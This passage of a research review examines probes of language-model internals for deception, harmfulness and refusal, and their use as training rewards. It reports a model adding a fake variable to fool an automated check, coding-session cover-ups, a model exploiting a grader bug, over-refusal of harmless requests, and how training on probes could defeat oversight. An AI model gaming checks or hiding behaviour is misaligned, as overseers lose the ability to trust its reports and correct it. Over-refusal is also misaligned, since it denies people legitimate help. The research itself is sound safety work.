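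The card also reports a test of the contrast method on a different concept, the model's awareness of being tested. Anthropic built a direction for this awareness from prompts that did or didn't call the situation a test. The probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the activation verbalizer. Neither method is a reference standard, so the disagreement doesn't show which was wrong. Suppressing similar directions in an early version of the model raised its deception scores slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 also lists deception tests under this kind of suppression.

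Developers may want a broader target than lying. During training, Mythos Preview was told not to use macros but used them anyway and added an unused variable, `No_macro_used=True`, apparently to fool an automated check. The traditional definition of lying excludes statements made to something the speaker believes is a machine, but most developers would still want to catch this behavior.

The experiments on open models mostly used models far smaller than frontier ones, and outsiders can't run such experiments on closed models without the developer's help. Training may matter as much as size. Jayabahu cites work by Taufeeque and colleagues in which probes averaged an AUROC of 0.376 on unfamiliar data after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, although the training never used the probes' scores. A hit rate or cut-off from an open model is therefore weak evidence about a frontier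 model.

The flaws in the training data should carry over better to other models, because instruction pairs don't separate obedience, role and intent, whichever model is used. Natarajan and colleagues studied only conversation and question answering, whereas both cover-ups in Anthropic's card happened in coding sessions, so the findings also need testing in that setting.

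## Harmfulness and refusal

Developers who reward honesty also need a measure of harm, because an honest answer can be harmful, such as a working recipe for a nerve agent. Probes can separate harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly within a dataset, but the label "harmful" can mean several things.

### What "harmful" can mean

On a common philosophical account, an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. A standard objection involves two poisoners. The first poisons a man's coffee, but the second would have done so a minute later if the first hadn't. The man is no worse off than he would otherwise have been, yet the first poisoner surely harmed him. Similarly, if a language model writes a script for a fraudster who would have found the same one on another website, the account implies that the model harmed nobody.

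An act can be wrong without making anyone worse off, as when someone breaks a promise to a person who has died. Words can offend people without harming them. A provider's policy lists what its model may do, and can forbid harmless things for legal or commercial reasons. A model's tendency to refuse may not match what is harmful, wrong, offensive or against the provider's policy.

| Request | Does helping cause harm? | Is helping wrong? | Is it offensive? | Does it breach policy? | Does the model refuse? |
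|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I kill the lights in my room?" | no | no | no | no | sometimes |
| "Could you kindly draft a letter, as if from her bank, asking my grandmother for her PIN?" | probably | yes | no | yes | usually |
| "I promised my late father I'd never sell his watch. Please write the advert." | no | arguably | no | no | no |
| "Write a filthy limerick about my own football team." | no | no | to some | depends on the provider | sometimes |
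| A customer asks an airline's chatbot for a cake recipe. | no | no | no | perhaps | often |

A detector of violent words would flag the first request and miss the second. Models also mistake harmless requests for harmful ones because of violent wording. Llama 3, for example, refused to explain "the easiest way to sever my employment with a company" and then suggested a career counsellor.

### Two places to read a request

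According to *Minionese* (2026), early work found that a single direction largely controls whether a model refuses, and later work found several. Researchers often assumed that the refusal direction also represents harmfulness, but Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that the two are distinct. They studied the open chat models Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

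Chat software adds a few formatting tokens after the user's instruction to mark where it ends and the reply begins. Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the instruction with those at the last formatting token. The model has processed the full instruction by either point, so both sets of activations could carry information about all of it.

At each position and layer, they averaged the activations for harmful requests the model refused and for harmless requests it accepted. They then scored other activations *h* by

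s(h) = cos(h, refused harmful average) − cos(h, accepted harmless average)

An activation with cosines of 0.8 and 0.6 scores 0.2, so it is closer to the refused harmful requests. The two averages can't show whether the groups differ by harm or by refusal, because the two always go together in them. Requests that the model handled wrongly can:

| Request | At the last token of the instruction | At the last token of the prompt |
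|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but accepted | mostly closer to refused harmful | closer to accepted harmless |
| Harmless, but refused | mostly closer to accepted harmless | closer to refused harmful |

Activations group mainly by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and mainly by refusal at the end of the prompt. Among the positions Zhao and colleagues tested, only the last token of the instruction had activations that grouped both kinds of mistake, refusing harmless instructions and accepting harmful ones, by harmfulness in all three models.

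Phrasing might explain part of the first column. The refused harmless requests and some of the accepted ones came from XSTest, a collection of innocent prompts with alarming words. The harmful requests came from other collections, and the examples printed in the paper are mostly commands, such as "Create a fake news article". Activations at the end of the instruction might therefore group partly by phrasing. But phrasing can't explain the second column, because the same requests switch groups there.

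### The inverted question

Zhao and colleagues took the difference of means at each position to get a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. Adding either one to harmless requests can make a model refuse them. On Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals up to 94% of the time and the refusal direction up to 100%.

This experiment doesn't show whether the harmfulness direction makes the model represent the request as harmful or triggers a refusal without changing how the model represents the request. The cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions is only about 0.1 on Llama 2, but the work on truth directions showed that orthogonal probes can still classify nearly all examples the same way.

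Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which the two explanations predict different answers. The prompt contains a description of what the user wants, followed by the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. A model that sees harm should now answer "Certainly", while a push towards refusing should still produce "No".

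| Added to a harmless request | Reply to the ordinary request | Reply to the inverted question |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | an answer | "No" |
| Harmfulness direction | often a refusal | often "Certainly" |
| Refusal direction | a refusal | mostly "No" |

On Qwen2, adding the harmfulness direction increasingly changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it as "No". Subtracting the harmfulness direction on harmful requests made the model answer "No". These results are better evidence than refusals alone because they rule out the possibility that both directions just make the model decline.

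In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction makes the model refuse ordinary requests, so it is unlikely to be just making the model say yes. This evidence is weaker for Qwen2, where the direction produced far fewer refusals.

The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the inverted question but added the refusal direction to every token in the prompt. They did this because the refusal direction had little effect when added only to the earlier tokens. The two directions' effects might have been less sharply opposed if both had been added to the same tokens.

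The test also doesn't separate harm from the other properties that go with it. The results were similar when the question was whether the prompt encouraged wrongdoing or conflicted with ethical standards, so the direction could represent harm, wrongness or a general sense that a request sounds bad.

### How the models differ

The results support the claim more strongly in some of the three models than in others. Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness readout as a detector by averaging the score *s* across layers at the last token of the instruction and classifying a request as harmful if the average was positive.

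| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted requests that the readout calls harmful | 93.9% | 59.3% | 54.6% |
| Harmless but refused requests that the readout calls harmless | 100% | 78.5% | 91.6% |
| Layers where activations at the end of the prompt start to group by refusal | later | early | early |
| Refusals caused by the harmfulness direction | far fewer than by the refusal direction | nearly as many | far fewer |
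| Results shown for the inverted question | no | yes | yes |

The first row matters most for the claim that models recognise harm even when they accept a harmful request. For Llama 3 and Qwen2, the readout classified as harmless more than 40% of the harmful requests that the models had accepted. In those cases, the model may have failed to recognise the harm.

*HARC* (2026) reports separate harmfulness and refusal directions in five model families. The causal result has held up less well. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), a single-author preprint, repeated the inverted-question test on newer models. The harmfulness direction flipped 33% of replies on Qwen2.5 14B and 23% on Llama 3.1 8B. But in a stricter test on the Llama model, which used random directions of the same size as a control, it flipped none and pushed replies towards "safe".

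### Harm and moral judgment

Reblitz-Richardson also asked whether refusal draws on a model's moral judgment, which Ying and colleagues had treated as one of their five kinds of truth. The main experiment used OLMo-3 7B and 42 pairs of similar requests that should get opposite moral verdicts. Reblitz-Richardson copied only part of the activations from one request in a pair to the other, the part along chosen moral directions, which were found by contrasting moral text with neutral text. The table gives the effect of this partial copy as a share of the effect of copying the full activations.

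| Moral directions swapped | Effect on moral judgment | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Swapping more moral directions kept changing OLMo-3's verdict, but those beyond the third had no further effect on refusal. Swapping a single harm direction reproduced 0.33 of the effect on refusal, more than swapping all 16 moral directions did. This suggests that the model's refusals depend on a narrow harm signal, and depend little on the wider moral information it uses to reach a verdict.

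The evidence is thin, however. OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of the most severe requests in one test, and the only reported confidence interval for the gap between judgment and refusal includes zero. In Llama 3.1 8B, the moral directions affected refusal (0.85) about as much as judgment (0.79). So refusal may depend on harm in one model and on something closer to wrongness in another.

### Kinds of harm

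Zhao and colleagues also fitted harmfulness and refusal directions separately for different categories of harmful request. On Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the harmfulness directions for the other categories. The refusal directions were more alike, and the one for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.89 with the others.

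They then gave the model harmful requests about hate, harassment and violence with the inverted question, and subtracted harmfulness directions derived from several categories. A "No" meant the model no longer judged the request harmful.

| Direction subtracted | "No" answers |
|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 100% |
| Adult content | 100% |
| Average of all categories | 52% |
| Political campaigning | 32% |

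Zhao and colleagues conclude that models have a detailed understanding of different risks. They found more variation between risk categories in Llama 3 and Qwen2 than in the older Llama 2, and suggest that more capable models make finer distinctions.

But the directions may differ partly because their topics differ. Each one comes from comparing harmful requests about one subject with general harmless requests, so it can reflect the subject as well as the harm. The same concern applies to *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025), which fitted 55 accurate probes for different kinds of harm, each from ten harmful prompts and ten ordinary ones. A fairer test would compare harmful and harmless requests about the same subject.

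The categories also mix harmful requests with requests that only violate a provider's policy. A provider may have good reasons to restrict adult content or political campaigning, but many such requests harm nobody. A probe fitted on these labels learns what the dataset's compilers thought a model should refuse, which may be why the political direction had so little effect on requests about violence.

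### What post-training adds

If harmfulness and refusal are separate, a model could learn them at different stages. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compared 18 models of 1 to 27 billion parameters before and after post-training. Linear probes could already distinguish harmful from harmless prompts before post-training, and post-training did not consistently improve them.

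Refusal changed much more. Weng and colleagues measured how far each layer's update favoured words that begin a refusal over words that begin an answer:

refusal evidence = log(total probability of refusal words / total probability of compliance words)

The value is 0 when refusal words are as likely as compliance words, and about 1.1 when they are three times as likely. The researchers measured how much each update raised this value, then subtracted the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. In the part of each layer that processes tokens separately, the total difference grew in all 18 models. The median share of positive contributions from the last quarter of the layers rose from 23% to 64%. Post-training therefore seems to teach models to act on a distinction they can already make.

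Weng and colleagues also complicate Zhao and colleagues' account of over-refusal, in which models refuse some requests that they internally represent as harmless. Weng and colleagues found that harmless prompts a model refused had higher harmfulness scores than those it answered, though lower scores than typical harmful prompts. Both findings can be right. If answered prompts average −0.6 and refused ones −0.2, both groups are on the harmless side, but the refused prompts are closer to the boundary. A model might refuse to discuss "severing" a job partly because it represents the request as somewhat more harmful than the harmless requests it answers.

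### Testing harmfulness probes on new prompts

Researchers usually take harmful requests from one dataset and harmless ones from another. The datasets differ in subject, length and phrasing, any of which could be enough to tell them apart. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) set out to show that harmfulness probes rely on such differences.

The probes classified at least 98% of prompts correctly when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100%, and usually above 95%. Since word counts alone usually do almost as well, the probes' accuracy is weak evidence that they detect anything beyond wording.

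The probes did far worse on new datasets. The accuracy of one probe, fitted on activations from Llama 3.1 8B, fell from 99.5% to 29.0% and 41.7% on two new sets of harmful requests, though it classified 86.0% of a new harmless set correctly.

Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the dangerous part of each harmful request with something innocent while keeping the sentence's form, so that "How to make a bomb", for example, became "How to make a bread". Finally, they had GPT-4o rephrase these innocent requests. The figures are for Llama 3.1 8B, with harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection.

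| Test prompts | Correct label | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original requests | harmful | 99.5% |
| Dangerous part replaced | harmless | 20.6% |
| Replaced and rephrased | harmless | 96.0% |

The probe flagged nearly 80% of the harmless requests as originally phrased, but fewer after they were reworded. On XSTest, the probes flagged between 40% and 80% of harmless prompts. These results are strong evidence that the probes rely heavily on phrasing and alarming words.

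Wang and colleagues report low accuracy on new datasets, but accuracy can fall because scores have shifted past the cut-off, even when a probe still ranks the prompts well. AUROC measures ranking and doesn't depend on a cut-off. David and Fomin (2026), who work for a security company, report in *Prompted to Discriminate* that earlier tests found AUROCs 8 to 16 points lower on unfamiliar datasets than on familiar ones, which is a substantial loss but far from a collapse. The models and classifiers differ between the studies, so I can't say how much of the drop found by Wang and colleagues comes from the cut-off.

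*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), one of those earlier tests, looked for traces of the datasets in a safety classifier. About 9.2% of the length of the classifier's direction lay in the part of the activation space that predicts which dataset a prompt came from, compared with 0.4% for random directions. Removing the dataset information didn't consistently improve transfer, so this overlap may not be the cause of the failures.

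*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports the strongest result in the probes' favour. Its probes clearly beat a word-based classifier on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. They also kept about the same AUROC on later versions of the same models, even though training had rotated the harmfulness direction by up to 35 degrees. On an independent set of prompts, however, the probes lost much of their advantage over the word-based classifier and flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

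The harmfulness direction of Zhao and colleagues is separate from these probes but has a similar problem. On a set of texts labelled for content moderation, their Qwen2 detector detected only 20% to 51% of harmful examples, depending on the category. Adding about 50 examples from the new dataset raised this to between 83% and 95%. The direction had been fitted on dangerous requests, but many of these texts are insults or rants. In the hate category, the text the detector ranked least harmful was an antisemitic passage about capitalism.

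The Llama 2 detector recognised at least 79% of the harmful texts in every category without extra examples. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 represents different harms more similarly. But on another dataset, the detector misclassified about 65% of safe messages as harmful, so it may flag most texts, whether or not they are harmful.

The models may recognize harmful prompts better than the probes do. Wang and colleagues asked three of the models to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, and each was right at least 96.5% of the time. But this test used only the original datasets, where judging by alarming words would also have given the right answer. A better comparison would have included prompts such as "How to make a bread".

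David and Fomin read the activations after adding an instruction to classify the message. This raised average AUROC across nine datasets by up to about 4 points. The labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign". Poulis and colleagues had also found that asking for a verdict helped truth probes transfer between some tasks. David and Fomin say they don't claim that their probe measures real harmfulness.

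### Training where people disagree

Penalising the harmfulness score itself would make little sense, because the user writes the request. A model could lower the penalty only by registering less harm. Developers would need to tie the score to the model's response, for example with

reward = score(request) × (1 if the model refuses, −1 if it answers)

where a positive score means harmful. This favours refusing requests with positive scores and answering the rest. Related ideas are already in use. HARC proposes coupling the harmfulness and refusal directions, and *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) uses a harmfulness readout during fine-tuning to balance learning from new examples against staying close to the original model.

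With the reward above, the cut-off becomes a rule for when to refuse. That may be acceptable for questions about bombs, where nearly everyone agrees about the harm. But suppose a heroin user asks how to inject more safely. Some people would say answering prevents infections and deaths, and others that it makes a dangerous habit easier to continue. They disagree about what would happen without the answer, and so about whether answering harms anyone.

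Probes fitted on clear cases still give such a request a score. Suppose that clearly harmful requests lie at (2, 0), clearly harmless ones at (−2, 0), and the heroin question at (−0.5, 1), where the second entry encodes any mention of illegal drugs. The directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) give identical scores to all the clear cases. But the first gives the heroin question −0.5, so training would reward an answer, while the second gives it 0.5, so training would reward a refusal. Which response training rewarded would depend on whether drugs happened to appear among the harmful examples, rather than on anyone's decision about which response was right.

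Adding contested requests to the training data would determine how the probe scores them, but someone would have to choose the labels. If developers used a majority vote, a request that 51% of annotators called harmful would get the same label as one that all of them called harmful. The probe would then learn the majority view of one group of annotators, or the provider's policy if the annotators followed its guidelines. A provider may legitimately train its model on its own policy, but it shouldn't describe the result as the model's understanding of harm.

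Some contested harms may also be hard to detect with a single direction. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tracked a harmfulness score through the layers of two models. In Llama 8B, the signal for violence and physical harm appeared around layer 9 on average, but the signal for social stereotypes appeared only around layer 19. The score also rose less steadily for stereotypes, with a steadiness of 0.58, compared with 0.81 for violence and 0.49 for harmless prompts. The paper concludes that one direction isn't enough for "diffuse, culturally contingent harms".

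The distance between a request's score and the cut-off is not a reliable measure of whether people agree about its harmfulness. "How do I kill the lights in my room?" could score well above the cut-off, though nobody thinks it harmful, and a joke about a national stereotype could score well below it, though many people would object. Developers who train only on clear scores and leave requests near the cut-off to people might therefore still train on errors and disputed cases.

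## Using an internal readout as a training reward

The most direct way to test whether training can aim at an internal readout is to reward a model with one and see what changes. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Features as Rewards* on hallucinations, the false details that language models invent when they answer factual questions. They work at Goodfire, the company that argues for using interpretability in training. They report a 58% fall in hallucinations with Gemma-3-12B, an open chat model from Google. That figure is for the trained model combined with probes that monitor its answers. Monitoring alone, without any training, achieves more than half of the reduction.

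### From a flagged claim to a reward

The probes learned from another model's verdicts. Gemma answered about 21,000 factual questions on subjects such as law, medicine and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable Google model, then extracted the checkable claims and looked each one up on the web twice, and only matching verdicts counted. Of nearly 5 million claims, it found 65% supported and 23% unsupported, and left the rest undecided. Gemini also graded about 659,000 of Gemma's attempts to correct or withdraw unsupported claims. Prasad and colleagues fitted four probes to predict these verdicts from Gemma's activations and used them in a training loop:

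1. One probe finds the claims. At each token, it predicts whether the token belongs to the same claim as the one before it.
2. Another probe estimates how likely each claim is to be a hallucination and flags those that score at least 0.7. Its AUROC on held-out claims was 0.94.
3. The model receives each flagged claim in a separate prompt, which describes the text as a student's work. It writes 32 replies, each of which can stand by the claim, correct it or retract it.
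4. Two more probes grade the replies, one for corrections and one for retractions. They read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma while it processes the reply.
5. The training algorithm makes a reply more likely if it earned more than the average for its claim, and less likely if it earned less.

These probes are small networks that learn which tokens to weigh most heavily, so they are more flexible than a single direction.

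A correction earns its probe's score, limited to the range from 0.1 to 0.95. Withdrawing a claim is easier than supplying the right fact, so a retraction earns only

0.65 × (probe's score − λ)

with the bracket limited to the same range. The value of λ keeps retractions near 40% of the replies. After each round it changes by 0.2 × (share of retractions − 0.4), so a round with 60% retractions raises it by 0.04 and makes later retractions worth less. An unreadable reply earns −0.2. A vague reply earns nothing, and neither does one that stands by the claim.

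Suppose four replies to a claim receive rewards of 0.8, 0.4, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.3, so the update makes the first two replies more likely, in proportion to 0.5 and 0.1, and the other two less likely, in proportion to 0.3 each.

The extra rule for retractions mattered. After 60 updates, the model correctly retracted about half of the false claims that the monitor caught, but corrected fewer than 3% of them. When training ended after 360 updates, it retracted about 36% and corrected about 17%.

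The frozen copy processes only the text of a reply, so by the earlier distinction this is feedback on outputs. The copy acts as a reward model that is built from Gemma's original weights and takes little compute to run. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a blog post about the paper, presents the use of a frozen copy as a safeguard, because the model can't raise its reward by changing its own activations. For the same reason, the experiment doesn't test the more ambitious proposal of rewarding a model for the activations it has while writing.

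### Where the 58% comes from

Prasad and colleagues tested the system on 999 new questions, with Gemini again as the judge. The table gives averages over three random seeds.

| Stage | Hallucinations per answer | Reduction, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Gemma | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model, without corrections in its text | 15.8 | 10 |
| Trained model, with corrections placed in its text | 9.6 | 35 |
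| After counting the errors that the corrections resolved | 7.4 | 13 |

The 10-point improvement in the model's ordinary answers was a side effect, because training rewarded only replies to flagged claims. The ordinary answers still contained about 63 claims each, so they had not become more accurate simply by being less specific.

The 35 points come from inserting corrections while the model is still writing. A typical correction begins "...actually, let me check that", and the model continues from there. Later claims then don't build on the error, and Goodfire suggests that the corrections may also make the model more accurate in general. A small part of the fall may come from the answers containing slightly fewer claims, about 59 each.

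The last 13 points come directly from the corrections. The monitor caught about 5.4 of the 9.6 hallucinations remaining per answer, and the model corrected or properly retracted 3.1 of those it caught. But the model also changed about 0.9 true claims per answer that the monitor had flagged by mistake. Prasad and colleagues count each of these as a new error, which leaves a net reduction of 2.2 errors per answer.

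For these figures, the reward probes also picked the best of 32 replies to each claim. With a single reply, the overall reduction is only slightly smaller, at about 57%. The next table compares that result with two alternatives. The 6% and 57% follow from the counts that Prasad and colleagues report.

| Model | Corrections recorded outside the text | Corrections placed in the text |
|---|---|---|
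| Untrained | 6% | 31% |
| Fine-tuned on the reward probes' data | 10% | 39% |
| Trained with probe rewards | 31% | 57% |

Monitoring the untrained model and inserting its own corrections already gives 31%. Training with probe rewards adds about 25 points in both columns, so the reward improved the model. This training also did better than ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, though the fine-tuning result comes from one run.

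Training taught the model to back down whenever the monitor flagged a claim, an effect the headline figure does not show. About one flag in seven was mistaken. When the monitor wrongly flagged a true claim, the untrained model stood by it 29% to 44% of the time, and the trained model almost never did. The reward rules probably explain this, since standing by a claim earned 0 even when the claim was true, and 0 is below average whenever another reply earns a positive reward.

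In about 3% of answers, the model made a mistaken correction that disrupted the rest of the text. For example, when asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real case, it said partway through its answer that it knew of no such case. It then alternated between discussing the case and retracting what it had written.

### A target narrower than truth

The reward measures whether Gemini, with web search, would approve of a reply. The evaluation also used Gemini, with largely the same prompts. If Gemini consistently rejects some kind of true claim, the probes will learn the mistake, training will reward the model for withdrawing such claims, and the evaluation will count the withdrawals as successes. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand, which makes large errors less likely. But the company that developed the method also ran the evaluation, so an independent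 test with a different judge would be valuable.

A reply can also satisfy the reward without stating anything true about the subject. In one answer, the model wrote that the European Commission had blocked a merger between Siemens and Alstom in 2005, but the Commission blocked it in 2019. The model then wrote that it wasn't aware of such a case in 2005 and advised the user to check the source, and Gemini graded this as a correct retraction. This behaviour is useful, but the training rewards admitting a particular error rather than truth. That specific target fits Ying and colleagues' suggestion that controlling a model requires specific directions, but Prasad and colleagues didn't compare it with a general truth probe.

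The researchers compared the probes with Gemma's own written grades. For each flagged claim, they sampled 256 replies from the untrained model and selected one. Choosing by probe score resolved about 34% of the hallucinations that the monitor had caught, compared with 22% when choosing by Gemma's grades and 17% when taking a single reply without selection. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's grades made the model hallucinate more.

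Prasad and colleagues conclude that Gemma's activations contain a good ranking of the replies, but that Gemma can't express this ranking in words. The comparison favours the probes, though, because the correction probe was trained on about 489,000 graded examples and Gemma graded without that training. Fine-tuning Gemma as a judge on the same examples would show how much of the probes' advantage comes from reading activations and how much from the labels.

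Goodfire offers several possible reasons why the model doesn't use the information, if it is present. Models also write fiction, so Gemma may not reliably detect that a question calls for accuracy. Earlier post-training may have rewarded confidently made-up answers. Or the parts of the network that check facts may be poorly connected to the parts that generate claims. The experiment doesn't distinguish among these explanations.

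The clearest advantage of the probes is their low cost. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 on computing rewards for the first 300 updates, and estimate that web searches by Gemini would have cost at least $344,000, about 90 times as much. The $3,800 excludes the cost of the labels used to train the probes. At the same price per search, labelling those 659,000 replies would cost about $23,000. With that included, Gemini searches would cost about 13 times as much as the probes for one run. Developers could reuse the probes in later runs, which would increase the saving.

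The reward probes also remained accurate after training, selecting replies about equally well whether applied to the trained model's activations or the frozen copy's. This is encouraging for using the same probe during and after training, but in this set-up changing the model's activations earned no reward.

### A smaller test on toxicity

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tested two ways of using a probe in training, one of which penalises the model's activations. They had a 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma with no safety training respond to toxic online comments, and a text classifier labelled each response toxic or not. They trained each probe on 500 examples to predict these labels from the average activation at layer 20. Ten probes trained on different examples had an average cosine similarity of only 0.25.

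Their first method was preference training, which makes a chosen response more likely relative to a rejected one. The model wrote five responses to each prompt, and the probe's lowest and highest toxicity scores determined which was chosen and which was rejected. For comparison, Wehner and Fritz also let the text classifier choose the pairs. In their other method, the model learned to predict toxic comments, as it might when training on unfiltered text, and a probe added a penalty:

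loss = prediction loss + λ × probe's toxicity score

Training on an internal readout adjusts the model's weights to lower the readout's score directly, so the model's activations are part of the training target. A developer might use this to teach a model the content of an unfiltered dataset without the model picking up the dataset's tone.

| Training | Toxic responses | AUROC of new probes fitted afterwards |
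|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs chosen by the text classifier | 11% | 0.770 |
| Preference pairs chosen by one probe | 14% | 0.926 |
| Preference pairs chosen by ten probes | 15% | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning on toxic comments, no penalty | 38% | 0.958 |
| The same, penalty from one probe | 35% | 0.973 |
| The same, penalty from ten probes | 35% | 0.957 |

Before training, 22% to 23% of responses were toxic. Choosing pairs with a probe reduced this, but less than choosing them with the text classifier. The comparison favours the classifier because it also measured the final toxicity. The penalty on activations barely helped, and the fine-tuned models remained more toxic than the original.

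Wehner and Fritz tested only 100 prompts and ran each condition once, so the gap between 38% and 35% is three responses. In a separate comparison, increasing λ from 1 to 1,000 had no consistent effect on toxicity. They call the results noisy and limit their conclusions accordingly.

They were surprised that probes still detected toxicity so well after preference training with probes, and better than after training with the classifier. They suggest that learning to prefer what the probe prefers encourages the model to keep the distinction the probe detects. That explanation is doubtful, because both versions trained the model only on the text of the chosen and rejected responses, and the probe was used only before training began.

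The fine-tuning result is more relevant to using a readout as a reward. The single probe used for the penalty ended with an AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.974 for probes on the model fine-tuned without a penalty, and newly fitted probes did as well as before. Wehner and Fritz think training lowered the probe's scores but mostly kept their order, so a monitor would need a new threshold. But the penalty hardly changed the model's behaviour, so this is a weak test of whether the readout would stay accurate under a penalty that did.

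### When checking the output is enough

Wehner and Fritz didn't expect their probes to beat the classifier, because toxicity is easy to detect in text. An experiment from July 2026 shows how little a probe can add in such cases. A small model with half a billion parameters learned arithmetic from rewards, but the grading program had a deliberate bug that made it also accept the total you get by treating every minus sign as a plus.

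The model found this loophole only after the experimenter printed the wrong total in the prompt as a hint and included an example of copying it. Within about five training steps, the model stopped calculating and copied the hint every time. A linear probe distinguished copied answers from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.998, but comparing the answer with the hint detected every copy, and the size of the answer alone gave an AUROC of 0.98. The probe's AUROC was only 0.565 before the model began to write, when a warning would have been most useful.

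The experimenter then changed the grader to require written steps, hoping that the model would learn to disguise its copying. The model learned to calculate instead, and its accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. This shows that a high AUROC doesn't justify using a probe when a simple check of the output works as well. It doesn't show that disguised cheating is rare, because the experiment used one small model on one artificial task.

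The usefulness of a probe reward therefore depends on what else could check the output. A program can check arithmetic almost for free. Web search can check many factual claims, but it is slow, so a probe that imitates it saves money. There may be no reliable external check for whether a model is hiding its intentions. A probe would be most valuable in that case, but it would also be hardest for developers to tell whether the training had worked.

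### Why a reward needs a better readout

A training target has to meet a higher standard than a detector, partly because training changes how often each kind of output occurs. Suppose 80% of a model's outputs are true and score 0.90 on a truth probe, 1% are plausible falsehoods that score 0.99, and the remaining 19% are obvious falsehoods that score near 0.

This is a good detector. Nineteen out of twenty falsehoods score below every true output, so the AUROC is 0.95. If a reviewer accepted every output scoring above 0.5, about one in 80 accepted outputs would be false.

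Now let training multiply the frequency of each output by

exp(score / b)

and rescale the results to add up to 100%. This is the ideal outcome of training that maximises the average score minus b times a standard measure of distance from the original model (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). A smaller b means stronger pressure to score well. The ratio of plausible falsehoods to true outputs becomes

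(1 / 80) × exp(0.09 / b)

because 0.09 is the gap between their scores.

| Training pressure | True outputs | Plausible falsehoods | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 1% | 0.73 |
| b = 0.1 | 97% | 3% | 0.90 |
| b = 0.05 | 93% | 7% | 0.91 |
| b = 0.02 | 47% | 53% | 0.95 |
| b = 0.01 | 1% | 99% | 0.99 |

Moderate pressure helps because it nearly eliminates the obvious falsehoods. Stronger pressure makes the model worse while the average score keeps rising, so developers who monitored only the score would think training was still going well. They also couldn't predict the decline from the AUROC on the original outputs, because a group that makes up 1% of those outputs hardly affects it.

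A readout used as a reward has to be right about the outputs that score highest, as well as the typical outputs that determine its quality as a detector. Limiting the reward so that every score above 0.95 counts as 0.95, as in the reward that Prasad and colleagues used for corrections, shrinks the gap to 0.05 and lowers the share of plausible falsehoods at b = 0.02 from 53% to 13%. A limit of 0.90 would remove the falsehoods' advantage completely, but to choose that limit, developers would have to know where the readout stops being reliable.

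Prasad and colleagues saw no such reversal. Gemini's grades for the corrections were still improving after 360 updates, but longer or stronger training could give a different result. The example also assumes that the probe keeps giving the same output the same score, but training can weaken the correlation between a readout and the behaviour it is meant to track.

### Training tool or independent test

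Many people who work on AI safety think developers should use internal readouts only to evaluate models. Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes two well-known warnings against training on them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, wrote in 2022, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In 2025 the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability "The Most Forbidden Technique".

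A lie detector that played no part in training can show that the training failed, much like a test set, which researchers keep out of training so they can measure the result fairly. If the detector's score becomes part of the reward, a good score is much weaker evidence that the model is honest.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, replies in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He argues that all training optimises an imperfect stand-in for what developers want, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow stand-ins based on behaviour but forbid those based on internals. He also doubts that there is a dependable test set to protect, since he doesn't trust any existing lie detector and regards the interpretability results in Anthropic's system cards as experimental.

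A critic in the comments answers that behaviour and internals aren't interchangeable, because the internals produce the behaviour. Developers who train on behaviour can still check the model's written reasoning and its activations. But if they train on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, they have no earlier stage left to check. Nanda replies that interpretability includes many methods, so if training makes linear probes unreliable, more complex probes or readouts of other concepts may still work.

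The two sides also disagree about the burden of proof. The critic expects companies to adopt any technique that seems to fix a problem, unless someone has shown that it makes the detectors unreliable. Nanda thinks other researchers could easily test whether it does, and considers that test a priority. He also expects frontier companies to be slow to adopt the technique because it would complicate their training systems, though another commenter estimates that adding a probe score to the reward would take a few days at most.

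Nanda thinks some uses of internals are riskier than others. He worries most about refitting the probe regularly during training, for example every 100 steps, because this could eventually produce a model that no probe can read. If the probe is frozen instead, researchers may still be able to fit a new one after training. Wehner and Fritz managed to do this, though in a small model whose behaviour the penalty had barely changed. Nanda expects interventions to work best when the model has another good way of doing its task, because training is then less likely to undermine them.

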